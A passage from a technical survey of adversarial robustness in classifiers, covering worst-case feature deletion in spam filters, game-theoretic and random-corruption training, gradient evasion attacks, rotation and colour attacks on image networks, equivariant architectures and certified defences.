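Later work kept the unequal limits but looked for better ways to set them. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) derives them from the importance of features and the correlations between them, and reports better resistance to realistic attacks on malware, credit-risk and spam classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) models the attacker's finances directly, including how much a successful attack is worth. *CaFA* (2025) scales changes to each column of a table by that column's usual range, since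 the same numerical change can take very different amounts of effort in different columns. Limits based on the money and effort an attacker actually needs are easier to justify than limits based on mutual information, but the designer has to find out how much the attacker needs.

Correctly estimating how hard each feature is to corrupt protects a filter only for a time. Dekel and colleagues expect a spammer to keep corrupting features one by one until the designer has to invent new ones and retrain. They think a dense classifier slows this arms race and gives the designer more time to respond.

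### The cost of training

Standard solvers could not exploit the structure of the linear programme, so in 2008 Dekel and Shamir had to split the training data into chunks, train on each one and average the weights. For the 2010 paper, the team wrote a specialised interior-point solver, which repeatedly solves a large system of linear equations. Each example's auxiliary variables are linked to those of other examples only through the shared weights, so the solver can eliminate them one example at a time. This reduces the time per iteration from the order of md³ to md², and the memory from md² to md. About 100 iterations are enough for most problems.

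For 12,000 pictures of two MNIST digits, the linear programme has about 9.4 million variables, and each iteration takes roughly 180 billion operations. The perceptron takes on the order of 100 million operations for its single pass if it finds the deletions by sorting, and its memory use does not grow with the number of examples. Dekel and colleagues considered the perceptron the more practical of their two algorithms, although the linear programme seemed more accurate against deletion.

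The table compares the computational requirements of the three lines of work for m examples and d features, omitting constant factors. The search times are for sorting, which finds the exact worst deletion only when all features have the same value.

| Method | Training time | Memory | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDROP as a quadratic programme | Up to (md)³ per step with a standard solver | Up to (md)² | Globerson and Roweis considered about 1,000 examples with 1,000 features feasible |
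| Bundle solver used by Teo and colleagues | md log d per round, a few hundred rounds at most | md, plus d per round | 4,000 emails with 206,908 features |
| Linear programme of Dekel and colleagues | md² per iteration, about 100 iterations | md | Pairs of MNIST digits, on a server with 16 GB of memory |
| Clipped perceptron | md log d for one pass | d | Pairs of MNIST digits, reading one example at a time |

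## 2009 to 2014: is the worst case the right opponent?

The methods of Globerson and Roweis, Teo and colleagues, and Dekel and colleagues all train against an opponent who does as much damage as the rules allow. Other researchers soon questioned this choice. Some showed that ordinary regularisation already protects against certain disturbances, while others argued that real spammers have their own aims, or that features usually go missing by chance. The worst-case methods also did not cover some attacks, and some tests were too easy to show how well any classifier would hold up.

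### Regularisation as a defence

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that an SVM is already trained against one kind of opponent. This opponent can move the m training examples by δ₁, …, δₘ, but has a single budget c for all of them:

‖δ₁‖\* + … + ‖δₘ‖\* ≤ c

If no linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, training against the worst such disturbance is the same as minimising

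c‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The sum is the ordinary hinge loss, and c‖w‖ is a regularisation penalty. SVMs normally penalise ‖w‖² instead, but the two penalties give the same solutions once the constant is adjusted.

The proof is short. Moving an example by δ lowers its margin by at most ‖w‖ · ‖δ‖\*, so the whole budget can add at most c‖w‖ to the total loss. The opponent can always add this much by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, and there is at least one because the classes are not separable. For example, if ‖w‖ = 2 and c = 0.5, the margin of such an example can fall from −0.2 to −1.2, which raises its loss from 1.2 to 2.2.

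The star denotes the dual norm, which matches each penalty on the weights with a way of measuring the disturbance.

| Penalty on the weights | Measure of the disturbance |
|---|---|
| Length of the weight vector | Length of the disturbance |
| Sum of the absolute weights | Largest change to any one feature |
| Largest absolute weight | Sum of the changes to all features |

The last row best describes an attacker who makes large changes to a few features. This supports Dekel and colleagues' decision to cap the largest weight.

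Xu and colleagues consider the earlier methods too pessimistic because they give the opponent a separate budget for every example, so the total disturbance across m examples can reach mc. They cite experiments in which an ordinary regularised classifier often did better than a worst-case one when the disturbance was neutral noise. But a spammer can misspell a word in every message, and with 1,000 training examples and c = 0.5, the shared budget allows an average movement of only 0.0005 per example. Setting c to 500 would cover a separate budget of 0.5 for each example, but such a heavy penalty could outweigh the training data.

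The equivalence also does not cover most task invariances. It requires the same set of disturbances for every example, and the set must extend equally far in opposite directions. Word deletion meets neither condition, since a spammer can only delete words that a message contains, and deletion only lowers a feature from 1 to 0. Rotation fails the first condition because it changes different pixels in different pictures. Stronger regularisation cannot make up for this. In the earlier example with x = (3, 1, 1, 1), the ordinary SVM makes the first weight three times as large as the others whatever the value of C, while FDROP makes it a third as large as the others.

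With a kernel, the equivalence applies to disturbances in the kernel's feature space, where an example may move to points that no real input can reach. An appendix to the paper claimed that for some common kernels, the worst disturbance of the input and a corresponding one in feature space do exactly the same damage. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines"*, disproved this with a counterexample. The Gaussian kernel maps every input to a point at distance 1 from the origin. If w is the point that x maps to, x already has the highest score any input can have, but moving freely in feature space can raise the score further. The error does not affect the main results. Protection in feature space still implies protection against small changes to the input, though it may be more cautious than necessary.

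### Spammers with their own interests

A spammer wants to sell something, which is not the same as wanting the filter to perform as badly as possible. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, therefore gave the two sides separate costs. In the version that Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, tested on email, the designer chooses the weights w and the senders choose altered messages x′ᵢ. With all n messages counting equally, their costs are

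designer: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ/2)‖w‖²

senders: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w·x′ᵢ, −1) + (σ/2n) Σᵢ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here ℓ is a smooth loss and −1 is the label for legitimate mail. Senders, including legitimate ones, incur a loss when a message looks like spam and a penalty for altering it. The constant σ sets the size of that penalty.

Both sides choose at the same time. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can lower its own loss by changing only its own choice. If there are several equilibria, the designer may prepare for one while the senders play another, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. The designer therefore needs to know that there is exactly one equilibrium.

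At least one equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties are strongly convex, and both sides choose from bounded, convex sets. The last condition excludes features that can only be 0 or 1, so the model has to let senders include fractions of a word. This makes the filter more defensive than necessary, though less defensive than one trained against the worst case.

Uniqueness is harder to guarantee. The 2009 paper had a theorem that required little more than convex losses that push the score in opposite directions. Christian Kanzow found a flaw in its proof, which inferred a property of a sum of two matrices from their separate eigenvalues. The 2012 paper replaced the theorem with stricter conditions. The two losses must have the same curvature, and for the game above with the logistic loss, it is enough that

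ρσ ≥ 1

If alterations carry only a small penalty for the senders, the designer must regularise more strongly. In experiments, the solvers still found a single equilibrium when ρσ was as low as one quarter. At one eighth or one sixteenth, some runs failed to converge or arrived at different equilibria.

Brückner and colleagues tested two equilibrium filters, one based on logistic regression (a linear classifier with a smooth loss) and one on a smoothed SVM. They used four email collections of 75,000 to 170,000 messages each, training on 400 of the oldest messages and testing on later ones in chronological order, in some cases covering several years. One comparison method was FDROP with K = 25, restricted to deletions from spam. The table shows how often each filter did significantly better or worse than another over 20 periods in each of the four collections, 80 comparisons in all.

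| Filter | Better : worse than the ordinary SVM | Better : worse than FDROP |
|---|---|---|
| FDROP | 20 : 30 | – |
| Equilibrium logistic regression | 57 : 8 | 57 : 5 |
| Equilibrium SVM | 65 : 2 | 57 : 3 |

FDROP did worse than the ordinary SVM more often than it did better, which is evidence against worst-case deletion as a model of how spam changes over time. But the equilibrium itself may not explain the lead of the other two filters, because their simulated senders could add words as well as delete them, while FDROP's opponent could only delete. On mail from an email provider, the senders in the logistic game added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and deleted 31.2. A worst-case method that allowed additions would have been a fairer comparison.

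The equilibrium filters did worse than ordinary ones when nobody altered the mail. On the provider's messages, the logistic version had an F-measure (a combined score for catching spam and avoiding false alarms) of 0.924, compared with 0.957 for ordinary logistic regression. When senders played the equilibrium, the logistic version scored 0.925 and ordinary logistic regression scored 0.912. The equilibrium filters took up to 150 times as long to train as the ordinary methods, and their advantage shrank as the training set grew.

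The main practical difficulty is choosing σ. Changing it made almost no difference on recent messages set aside for tuning but a clear difference on the later test messages, so the designer would have to know how much future spammers will mind changing their messages. Brückner and Scheffer also concede that the equilibrium can be worse than the minimax solution if the attacker is willing to sacrifice a lot to harm the filter. They developed a different model, in which the designer moves first, for attackers who can inspect the filter before acting.

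The two approaches are more similar than they look. Suppose that the two sides' losses are exact opposites, except that the attacker also incurs a penalty for each alteration. If this game has a unique equilibrium, it is the solution of a minimax problem that includes the penalty. FDROP instead allows up to K deletions without penalty and forbids any more.

### Features that go missing at random

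A broken sensor does not choose the most damaging moment to fail. van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features*, replaced the worst deletion with the average one. Their method, known as MCF, minimises

Σᵢ E[ℓ(x̃ᵢ, yᵢ)]

where x̃ᵢ is a randomly damaged copy of example i and E is the average over all possible damage. This is the same as training on infinitely many virtual examples, but for some losses there is a formula for the average, so the computer never has to generate them.

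Suppose that each feature disappears independently with probability q. For the exponential loss, e to the power of minus the margin, the average for one example is

∏ⱼ [q + (1 − q) exp(−y wⱼ xⱼ)]

Each feature contributes one factor, so d features need d factors instead of 2ᵈ damaged copies. The squared loss requires only the mean and variance of each damaged feature. The average logistic loss has no exact formula, so the method minimises an upper bound on it. Training time still grows linearly with the number of examples, although computing the gradient took about twice as long as usual for the exponential loss and ten times as long for the logistic loss.

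Like FDROP, MCF favours classifiers that spread their weight. For a spam message with three words, the weights (1.5, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½) both give a margin of 1.5 and an exponential loss of 0.22 when the message is intact. If each word disappears half the time, the average loss is 0.61 for the first set of weights and 0.52 for the second.

The method also improved accuracy on undamaged text, reducing the test error on Amazon product reviews by up to 22%. Deleting about 80% of the words in training usually gave the best results. Training on explicit damaged copies also helped, and the error kept falling as the number of copies per review rose to 256, but the formula gave a lower error still.

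To compare MCF with FDROP on MNIST, van der Maaten and colleagues deleted random pixels from the test digits. With half the pixels deleted, MCF reduced the error of ordinary training by 40% for the squared loss, 47% for the exponential loss and 60% for the logistic loss. They give FDROP's error rates only in a graph, where the logistic version of MCF beats FDROP at every level of deletion and the other two versions beat it only when many pixels are missing. The choice of loss probably does not explain MCF's lead, because FDROP uses the hinge loss, which did better than the logistic loss on these digits when neither had any protection.

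The test suited MCF, because the deletions were random and the team tuned each method on digits with the same share of missing pixels. In their longer paper, van der Maaten and colleagues argue that worst-case deletion is much rarer in practice than random deletion. That claim is plausible for faulty sensors and for writers who happen to choose other words, but not for spammers who test their messages against a filter.

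If a filter recognises a message by only two of its 100 words, deleting ten words at random removes both less than 1% of the time, so this weakness adds little to the average loss. An attacker who knows the two words can remove them every time. But if the designer has measured how often each sensor fails, MCF can use a different q for each one, whereas FDROP does not use this information.

### Swapping one word for another

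The attacker that FDROP assumes can delete the word "cheap" but cannot replace it with "inexpensive". In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik (2014) studied attackers who swap features for others that serve the same purpose, for example by using synonyms or replacing letters in a word.

They found that reducing the number of features is especially risky when attackers can replace one word with another of similar meaning. Suppose that "cheap", "inexpensive" and "bargain" all indicate spam, and that "cheap" is the most common in the training data. A method that selects a small vocabulary may keep only "cheap". The spammer can then write "inexpensive", which the filter ignores, and the advertisement stays just as persuasive. Deleting "cheap" without replacing it might have made the message less persuasive, so a limit on the number of changed words can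 underestimate how much this attacker can change without weakening the message.

Li and Vorobeychik's simple defence is to merge interchangeable features before training. The filter can replace the three words with one feature that is 1 if any of them occurs, so swapping "cheap" for "inexpensive" does not change the classifier's input. This reduces each message to a canonical form, a single version that stands for all equivalent messages. The classifier is invariant to these swaps by construction, so training does not have to search for the worst one, and there are fewer features to learn.

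Merging discards any difference between the words. If "bargain" is common in legitimate newsletters and "cheap" is not, the merged feature is less informative than "cheap" alone. The designer must also decide which features are interchangeable. A rule that merges words with similar spelling could wrongly merge "diagram" with "Viagra". That mistake would affect every message containing "diagram", even when nobody is attacking.

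Li and Vorobeychik also developed a more general method that does not merge features. It combines a penalty that favours sparse weights with an explicit model of how the attacker responds to the filter. This gives a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. As in the column generation of Teo and colleagues, the solver adds attacks as it finds them. The method allows for many kinds of attacker and significantly outperformed the alternatives in their tests, but such programmes become hard to solve as the number of features grows.

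### Attacks computed from the classifier's gradient

Dekel and colleagues had simulated attacks only on linear classifiers, and only with deletion or random noise. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) introduced a more general way to compute attacks. It works on any classifier whose score changes smoothly with the input, including neural networks and SVMs with smooth kernels.

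Let g(x) be the score, with positive values for malicious inputs, and let x₀ be the attacker's original input. The attack looks for an x that minimises

g(x) − λp(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where d measures the size of the change and p(x) estimates how common legitimate examples are near x. Starting from x₀, the program repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers this quantity fastest, which it finds from the gradient. If a step goes beyond the permitted changes, the program moves back to the nearest permitted point.

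For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is just w, so the attack always pushes in the same direction. For an SVM with a kernel k, it is a weighted sum over the support vectors:

∇g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ ∇k(x, xᵢ)

With a Gaussian kernel, every term in the score is close to zero far from the training data, so a search that uses only the score can stall there. The term λp(x) moves the search towards regions with many legitimate examples, where the classifier is more likely to accept the input.

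Like FDROP's deletions, this term can change the true class. Biggio and colleagues altered a handwritten 3 so that an SVM would classify it as a 7. Without the term, the attack fooled the SVM while the picture still didn't look much like a 7, but with the term the picture gradually came to resemble one. A person might then read it as a 7 too, so tests on pictures need a separate check that the class has stayed the same.

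Their main experiment used a more realistic set of transformations, on malicious PDF files. The features counted how often certain keywords occurred in a file. Removing an object could break the file or disable its malicious code, so the attack could only add keywords. Linear SVMs, SVMs with a Gaussian kernel and neural networks all detected unaltered malicious files accurately, but the attack evaded them with high probability. For the linear SVM, a few additions were often enough. The attack kept adding the keyword that lowered the score the most until it reached that keyword's permitted maximum, then moved on to the next.

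Keeping the classifier's weights secret gave little protection. Biggio and colleagues also trained a substitute classifier on a small, separately collected set of files and computed the attack on the substitute. The altered files then evaded the real classifier with high probability.

The results show the limits of the guarantee Xu and colleagues had proved. An SVM's regularisation protects it against a small total disturbance of the training set, but here the attacker could make a large change to a few well-chosen features of every file. High accuracy on ordinary test data did not reveal this weakness.

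A gradient search can still miss attacks, because it may get stuck in a local minimum. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the classifier is robust, though finding an attack that evades the classifier without changing the true class does prove a weakness.

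## From 2017: rotated, shifted and recoloured images against deep networks

By 2017, most image classifiers were deep neural networks. A network passes a picture through many layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to them, such as replacing negative values with zero. Classifying a picture takes one forward pass through the layers. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how the loss would change with each weight.

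The convexity proof of Teo and colleagues does not cover deep networks, so a solver for the worst-case training problem may return weights that are far from optimal. The worst-case transformation also becomes harder to find, and even the worst rotation angle for an image proved difficult to identify.

### Turned and shifted pictures

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, so an attack consists of three numbers, the angle and the two shifts. They compared four ways of choosing these numbers on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. One of the four, a grid search, tried 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles,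 or 775 combinations per picture. The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random changes | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 changes | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient search did no better than a single random change. Gradient methods work well when the attacker adds faint noise to the pixels. Here, though, the loss has many low peaks and flat stretches as the angle and shifts vary, and the search gets stuck on them. The angles that fool a network are often scattered, with harmless angles in between. Trying ten random changes is a much stronger attack and requires only the network's outputs, not its weights.

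Rotating and shifting an image together lowered accuracy far more than either change did alone. On MNIST, accuracy was 71.0% under the worst rotation, 89.8% under the worst shift and 26.0% under the worst combination of the two. Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether the networks failed only because the changes pushed parts of the picture out of the frame. They added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in the frame, and accuracy still fell to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

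### Warped shapes and shifted colours

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, gave the attacker much more freedom. Every pixel of the altered picture takes its value from a slightly displaced point in the original, so the attack chooses two numbers per pixel, or 2,048 for a CIFAR-10 picture. The attack minimises

L_adv + τ · L_flow

where L_adv is low when the network gives the class that the attacker wants, and τ sets the weight of the second term. L_flow adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels, which keeps the warp smooth. Shifting the whole picture leaves this term at zero, because all the pixels move together.

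A grid search over 2,048 numbers is impossible, so Xiao and colleagues used gradients instead. On three MNIST networks with accuracies of 98.6% to 99.1%, at least 99.95% of the attacks produced the chosen wrong class. On two CIFAR-10 networks with accuracies of 93.2% and 95.8%, the success rates were 99.6% and 98.8%.

To check that the warped pictures looked natural, they showed 93 people pairs of ImageNet-style photographs, one original and one warped, for two seconds. The participants picked the warped one as more realistic in 47% of 2,740 trials, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the difference. This test measured realism but not whether the true class stayed the same, and a warp that turned a 4 into a convincing 9 would also look realistic. L_flow penalises strong warps but sets no limit on them, so it does not define a fixed set of transformations that could be checked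 for such cases.

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, changed the colours instead. They described each pixel by its hue, its saturation (how strong the colour is) and its value (how bright it is). The attack adds the same random amount to every pixel's hue and another random amount to every pixel's saturation, and leaves the value unchanged. It makes up to 1,000 attempts, starting with changes in hue alone and gradually allowing larger changes in saturation. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network fell from 93.6% to 5.7%, and the network misclassified more than 14% of the pictures on the first attempt. The accuracy of a network trained to withstand pixel noise fell from 87.3% to 8.4%.

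They justify this transformation set with psychological evidence that people name objects by shape more than by colour. The transformations suit the CIFAR-10 classes, since a purple lorry is still a lorry, but not a classifier that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Later attacks restrict the colours more carefully. According to *Natural Color Fool* (2022), the ColorFool attack treats sky, water, plants and people separately because viewers are sensitive to their colours. *Natural Color Fool* takes its colours from a library of colour distributions. *SCOOTER* (2025) is a framework for testing such attacks on people. Its colour experiments include Hosseini and Poovendran's attack, and participants are screened for colour blindness.

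### Random copies, worst copies and votes

The simplest defence is random augmentation, which applies a new random change to each example each time it appears in training and needs no extra passes. On MNIST, it raised accuracy under the grid attack from 26.0% to 95.8%. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under the attack by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 10 points.

Random augmentation has the same weakness as training for average deletion, because it minimises the average loss and a rare failure adds little to that average. Suppose the network misclassifies a picture after 1% of the permitted changes. A random change exposes the failure once in 100 times, but an attacker who searches the grid will probably find it. The CIFAR-10 network trained in this way correctly classified 90.9% of the pictures after a random change, but only 58.9% after the worst one.

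Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained on the worst of ten random copies of each image, meaning the one with the highest loss. If 1% of the possible changes fool the network, the ten copies will include at least one of them about 10% of the time. Each example takes ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so training takes about six times as long. Searching the full grid would take 775 forward passes per example, making training almost 400 times as long if both kinds of pass take equal time.

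Voting is a defence applied only at test time. The network classifies several copies of the picture, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and outputs the most common label. Each copy takes one forward pass. The table shows the accuracy under the grid attack.

| Defence | Passes per training example | Passes per test picture | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
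| None | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Random augmentation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst of 10 | 10 forward, 1 backward | 1 | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Voting alone | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 per copy | 18.8% | 7.9% | 40.2% |
| Worst of 10 and voting | 10 forward, 1 backward | 1 per copy | 97.0% | 77.3% | 56.5% |

Worst-of-10 training left accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures unchanged at 76.1%. Voting over rotated copies of a picture helps little when the network has not learned to handle rotations. If the attacker has turned the picture by 30 degrees, the copies are at angles between 15 and 45 degrees, and such a network may get most of them wrong.

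These defences depend on easily overlooked details of the transformation. Rotating a picture leaves empty corners, which a program has to fill. A CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly transformed copies with black corners was 59.9% accurate when the attack also filled the corners with black, but 40.6% accurate when it filled them with a mirror image of the picture. Training on both kinds gave 57.0% and 52.6% respectively. Similarly, Hosseini and Poovendran raised accuracy under their colour attack to 69.1% by training on recoloured pictures, but expected the network to remain vulnerable to other kinds of change.

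### Networks with the symmetry built in

A designer can also build an invariance into the network. Most image networks use convolution, which slides a small pattern of weights, called a filter, across the picture and records how well it matches at each position. If the picture shifts, the record shifts with it. This property is called equivariance. In symbols, a layer Φ is equivariant if

Φ(T_g x) = T′_g Φ(x)

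so that changing the input by g has a predictable effect T′_g on the output. Invariance is the special case in which the output does not change at all.

Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, extended this to quarter-turns by applying every filter in four orientations, or eight if mirror images are included. When the image is rotated by a quarter-turn, the filter's four feature maps rotate too and swap places. After the last convolution, the network keeps only the strongest match over the four orientations, which makes its answer invariant to quarter-turns.

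On a version of MNIST with randomly rotated digits, this reduced the error from 5.0% to 2.3%. Taking the maximum over orientations after every layer reduced it only to 3.2%, because that discards how the parts of a digit are oriented relative to one another. On CIFAR-10, a network with quarter-turns and reflections had an error of 6.5%, compared with 9.5% for an ordinary network of the same design. When both also trained on flipped and shifted copies, their errors were closer, at 4.9% and 5.6%.

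Built-in symmetry needs no extra passes, but each pass takes longer. Cohen and Welling used fewer filters to keep the number of weights roughly constant. Since each filter produces four records, most layers still do about four times as many multiplications as an ordinary layer, or eight times with reflections.

The guarantee covers only the changes in the group. A network described in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) uses eight orientations, so it is exactly equivariant to rotations by multiples of 45 degrees but only approximately equivariant to the angles in between. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who turns a picture by ten degrees. The group may also include changes that alter the correct label, such as the half-turn that makes a 6 into a 9.

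Even the symmetry to shifts, which ordinary convolutional networks have by design, is incomplete in practice. Engstrom and colleagues reduced their network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 66.2% with shifts of up to three pixels. One likely reason is that many networks save computation by keeping only every second position of a layer's output. Cohen and Welling explain that such a layer is equivariant only to shifts by an even number of pixels. The edges of the image also disturb the symmetry.

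Despite these gaps, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo found in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) that rotation-equivariant networks were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than regular ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Special designs may not be necessary for small rotations, however. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) compared them with ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and found that regularization was enough to improve both accuracy and spatial robustness. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) takes a third approach, which rotates every picture to a standard orientation, or canonical form, before classifying it.

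Each new architecture handles one transformation or a family of related ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as the main direction of research on invariant networks in computer vision. It proposes a more general method, which takes any function that produces the change and trains on the worst examples that function can generate. This resembles the separate search routine of Teo and colleagues but lacks the convexity of their approach.

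### Rotations against pixel noise

An attacker may rotate an image and also add faint noise to its pixels. Engstrom and colleagues found that together the two attacks lower accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects, and that training against noise does not protect against rotations and shifts. Such training raised accuracy under the grid attack only from 2.8% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10, and lowered it from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST. Xiao and colleagues' warps also fooled noise-trained networks 28% to 50% of the time, far more often than the noise attacks they tried.

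Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, asked whether training for robustness to rotation makes networks less robust to pixel noise, and vice versa. As they widened the range of random rotations in training, the networks' answers became more stable under rotation but less stable under pixel noise, and the average distance from a test picture to the decision boundary shrank. This happened both in ordinary networks and in the kind that Cohen and Welling designed. Training against stronger noise also made the answers less stable under rotation.

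They also proved that the conflict is unavoidable for one artificial type of data. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability p and which rotation does not move. It also has d weak features, each with an average of only 2/√d in one direction or the other, which rotation shuffles. Together the weak features reveal the label almost perfectly. With 10,000 of them, though, an attacker can reverse them all by changing each by 0.04. If a classifier has an accuracy of at least 1 − η under random rotation, its accuracy under attack is at most

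1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p

With an accuracy of 97% under rotation, this limit is 35% when p = 0.6 and 89% when p = 0.9, so the conflict is severe only when the strong feature is unreliable. The theorem proves that a classifier cannot always have both kinds of robustness, but it does not show how closely real photographs resemble these data.

The next table shows results for one network on CIFAR-10. The rotations are random and cover the full circle, and the noise attack may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

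| Training | Unaltered | Random rotation | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| Rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Noise, then rotations | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Rotations, then noise | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Both at once | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Both, gradually increased | 65.0% | 61.4% | 36.0% |

When one kind of training followed the other, the network lost what it had learned from the first. Combining them from the start lowered accuracy under noise from 44.9% to 32.8%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures from 80.1% to 54.6%. Accuracy under noise was therefore 56% of accuracy on unaltered pictures for the noise-trained network, and 60% for the combined one. In this comparison, the drop under noise seems to come from the difficulty of recognising CIFAR-10 objects at every angle, rather than from greater sensitivity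 to noise.

The last row shows Kamath and colleagues' partial remedy, which widens the rotations from 120 to 150 to 180 degrees and raises the noise limit from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255 as training proceeds. Starting from a network already trained on rotations gave slightly better accuracy, 63.0% under rotation and 37.2% under noise. These tests use random rotations, so accuracy under the worst rotation would be lower.

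### Certificates for rotation and scaling

A grid search checks 31 angles, but an attacker might choose one in between. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change alters the classifier's answer, so it covers those angles too. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right and for which such a proof exists.

The simplest method uses interval bounds. For a given range of angles, it calculates the lowest and highest values that each pixel can take, then those that each layer can produce. If the correct class has the highest score even in the least favourable case, no angle in the range can cause a misclassification. But intervals don't capture how pixels change together. Suppose turning a picture from 0 to 10 degrees steadily raises one pixel from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers another from 0.8 to 0.2. Their sum is always 1, but the intervals allow anything from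 0.4 to 1.6.

In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019) avoid much of this loss with a system called DeepG. It bounds each pixel above and below by linear functions of the angle θ. In the example, the pixels are 0.2 + 0.06θ and 0.8 − 0.06θ, so their sum is exactly 1. Real pixel values do not change linearly with θ, so DeepG combines sampling with optimisation to find tight bounds that hold at every angle. It can handle any combination of transformations, such as a rotation followed by scaling.

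Such calculations were too slow to repeat during training. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) introduced a verifier 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, which made it possible to train networks for certification. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaced DeepG's linear bounds with piecewise linear ones, which can follow the pixel values more closely. It describes more precise verification as an open challenge.

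### Smoothing over the transformation

Randomised smoothing instead returns the answer that the underlying network gives most often when random noise alters the input. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applies the noise to the parameters of the transformation. For brightness, it adds a random amount ε to all pixels. If the attacker has already added b, the total is b + ε, so the attack shifts the centre of the noise. A small shift barely changes the distribution of noisy images, so it cannot much change how often the network gives each answer.

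Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B. The answer then stays the same for every shift smaller than

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.3, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit is 0.38, or 38% of the brightness range. Li and colleagues do not clip values that leave this range, as a real camera would, so the certificate covers a slightly idealised attack.

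Rotation needs more work because each turn requires estimating pixel values between the original grid points, so turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the picture to many closely spaced angles and use ordinary pixel noise to certify a small region around each result. They then calculate how far the picture at any angle in between can be from the nearest of these samples. If this distance is always within the certified region, the whole range of angles is safe.

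They compared their method with the other two on 500 test pictures per data set and allowed the other two up to 1,000 seconds per picture on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Change | Data | Intervals | DeepG | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, up to 30° | MNIST | 6.0% | 85.8% | 97.4% (up to 50°) |
| Rotation, up to 10° | CIFAR-10 | 20.2% | 62.5% | 70.6% |
| Rotation, up to 30° | CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 10.6% | 63.6% |
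| Rotation, up to 30° | ImageNet | – | – | 30.4% |
| Scaling, up to 30% | CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 58.8% |
| Brightness, up to 40% | ImageNet | – | – | 70.0% |

The brightness result is impressive, since the same attack reduced an undefended ImageNet network's accuracy from 74.4% to 18.4%. The benefit is less clear for rotation on ImageNet. Under the strongest rotation attack that Li and colleagues tried, the smoothed classifier scored 37.8% and the undefended network 37.0%. On unaltered pictures, the smoothed classifier scored only 46.2%, 28 points below the undefended network. Smoothing therefore provides a guarantee, but hardly any extra accuracy against known attacks. Halving the noise raised accuracy on unaltered pictures to 55.6% but lowered certified accuracy to 9.8%.

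Training for smoothing also helped against some changes outside the transformation set. The CIFAR-10 network trained for blur, brightness, contrast and shifts scored 67.4% on pictures with severe corruptions such as fog, snow and frost, compared with 53.9% for the undefended network.

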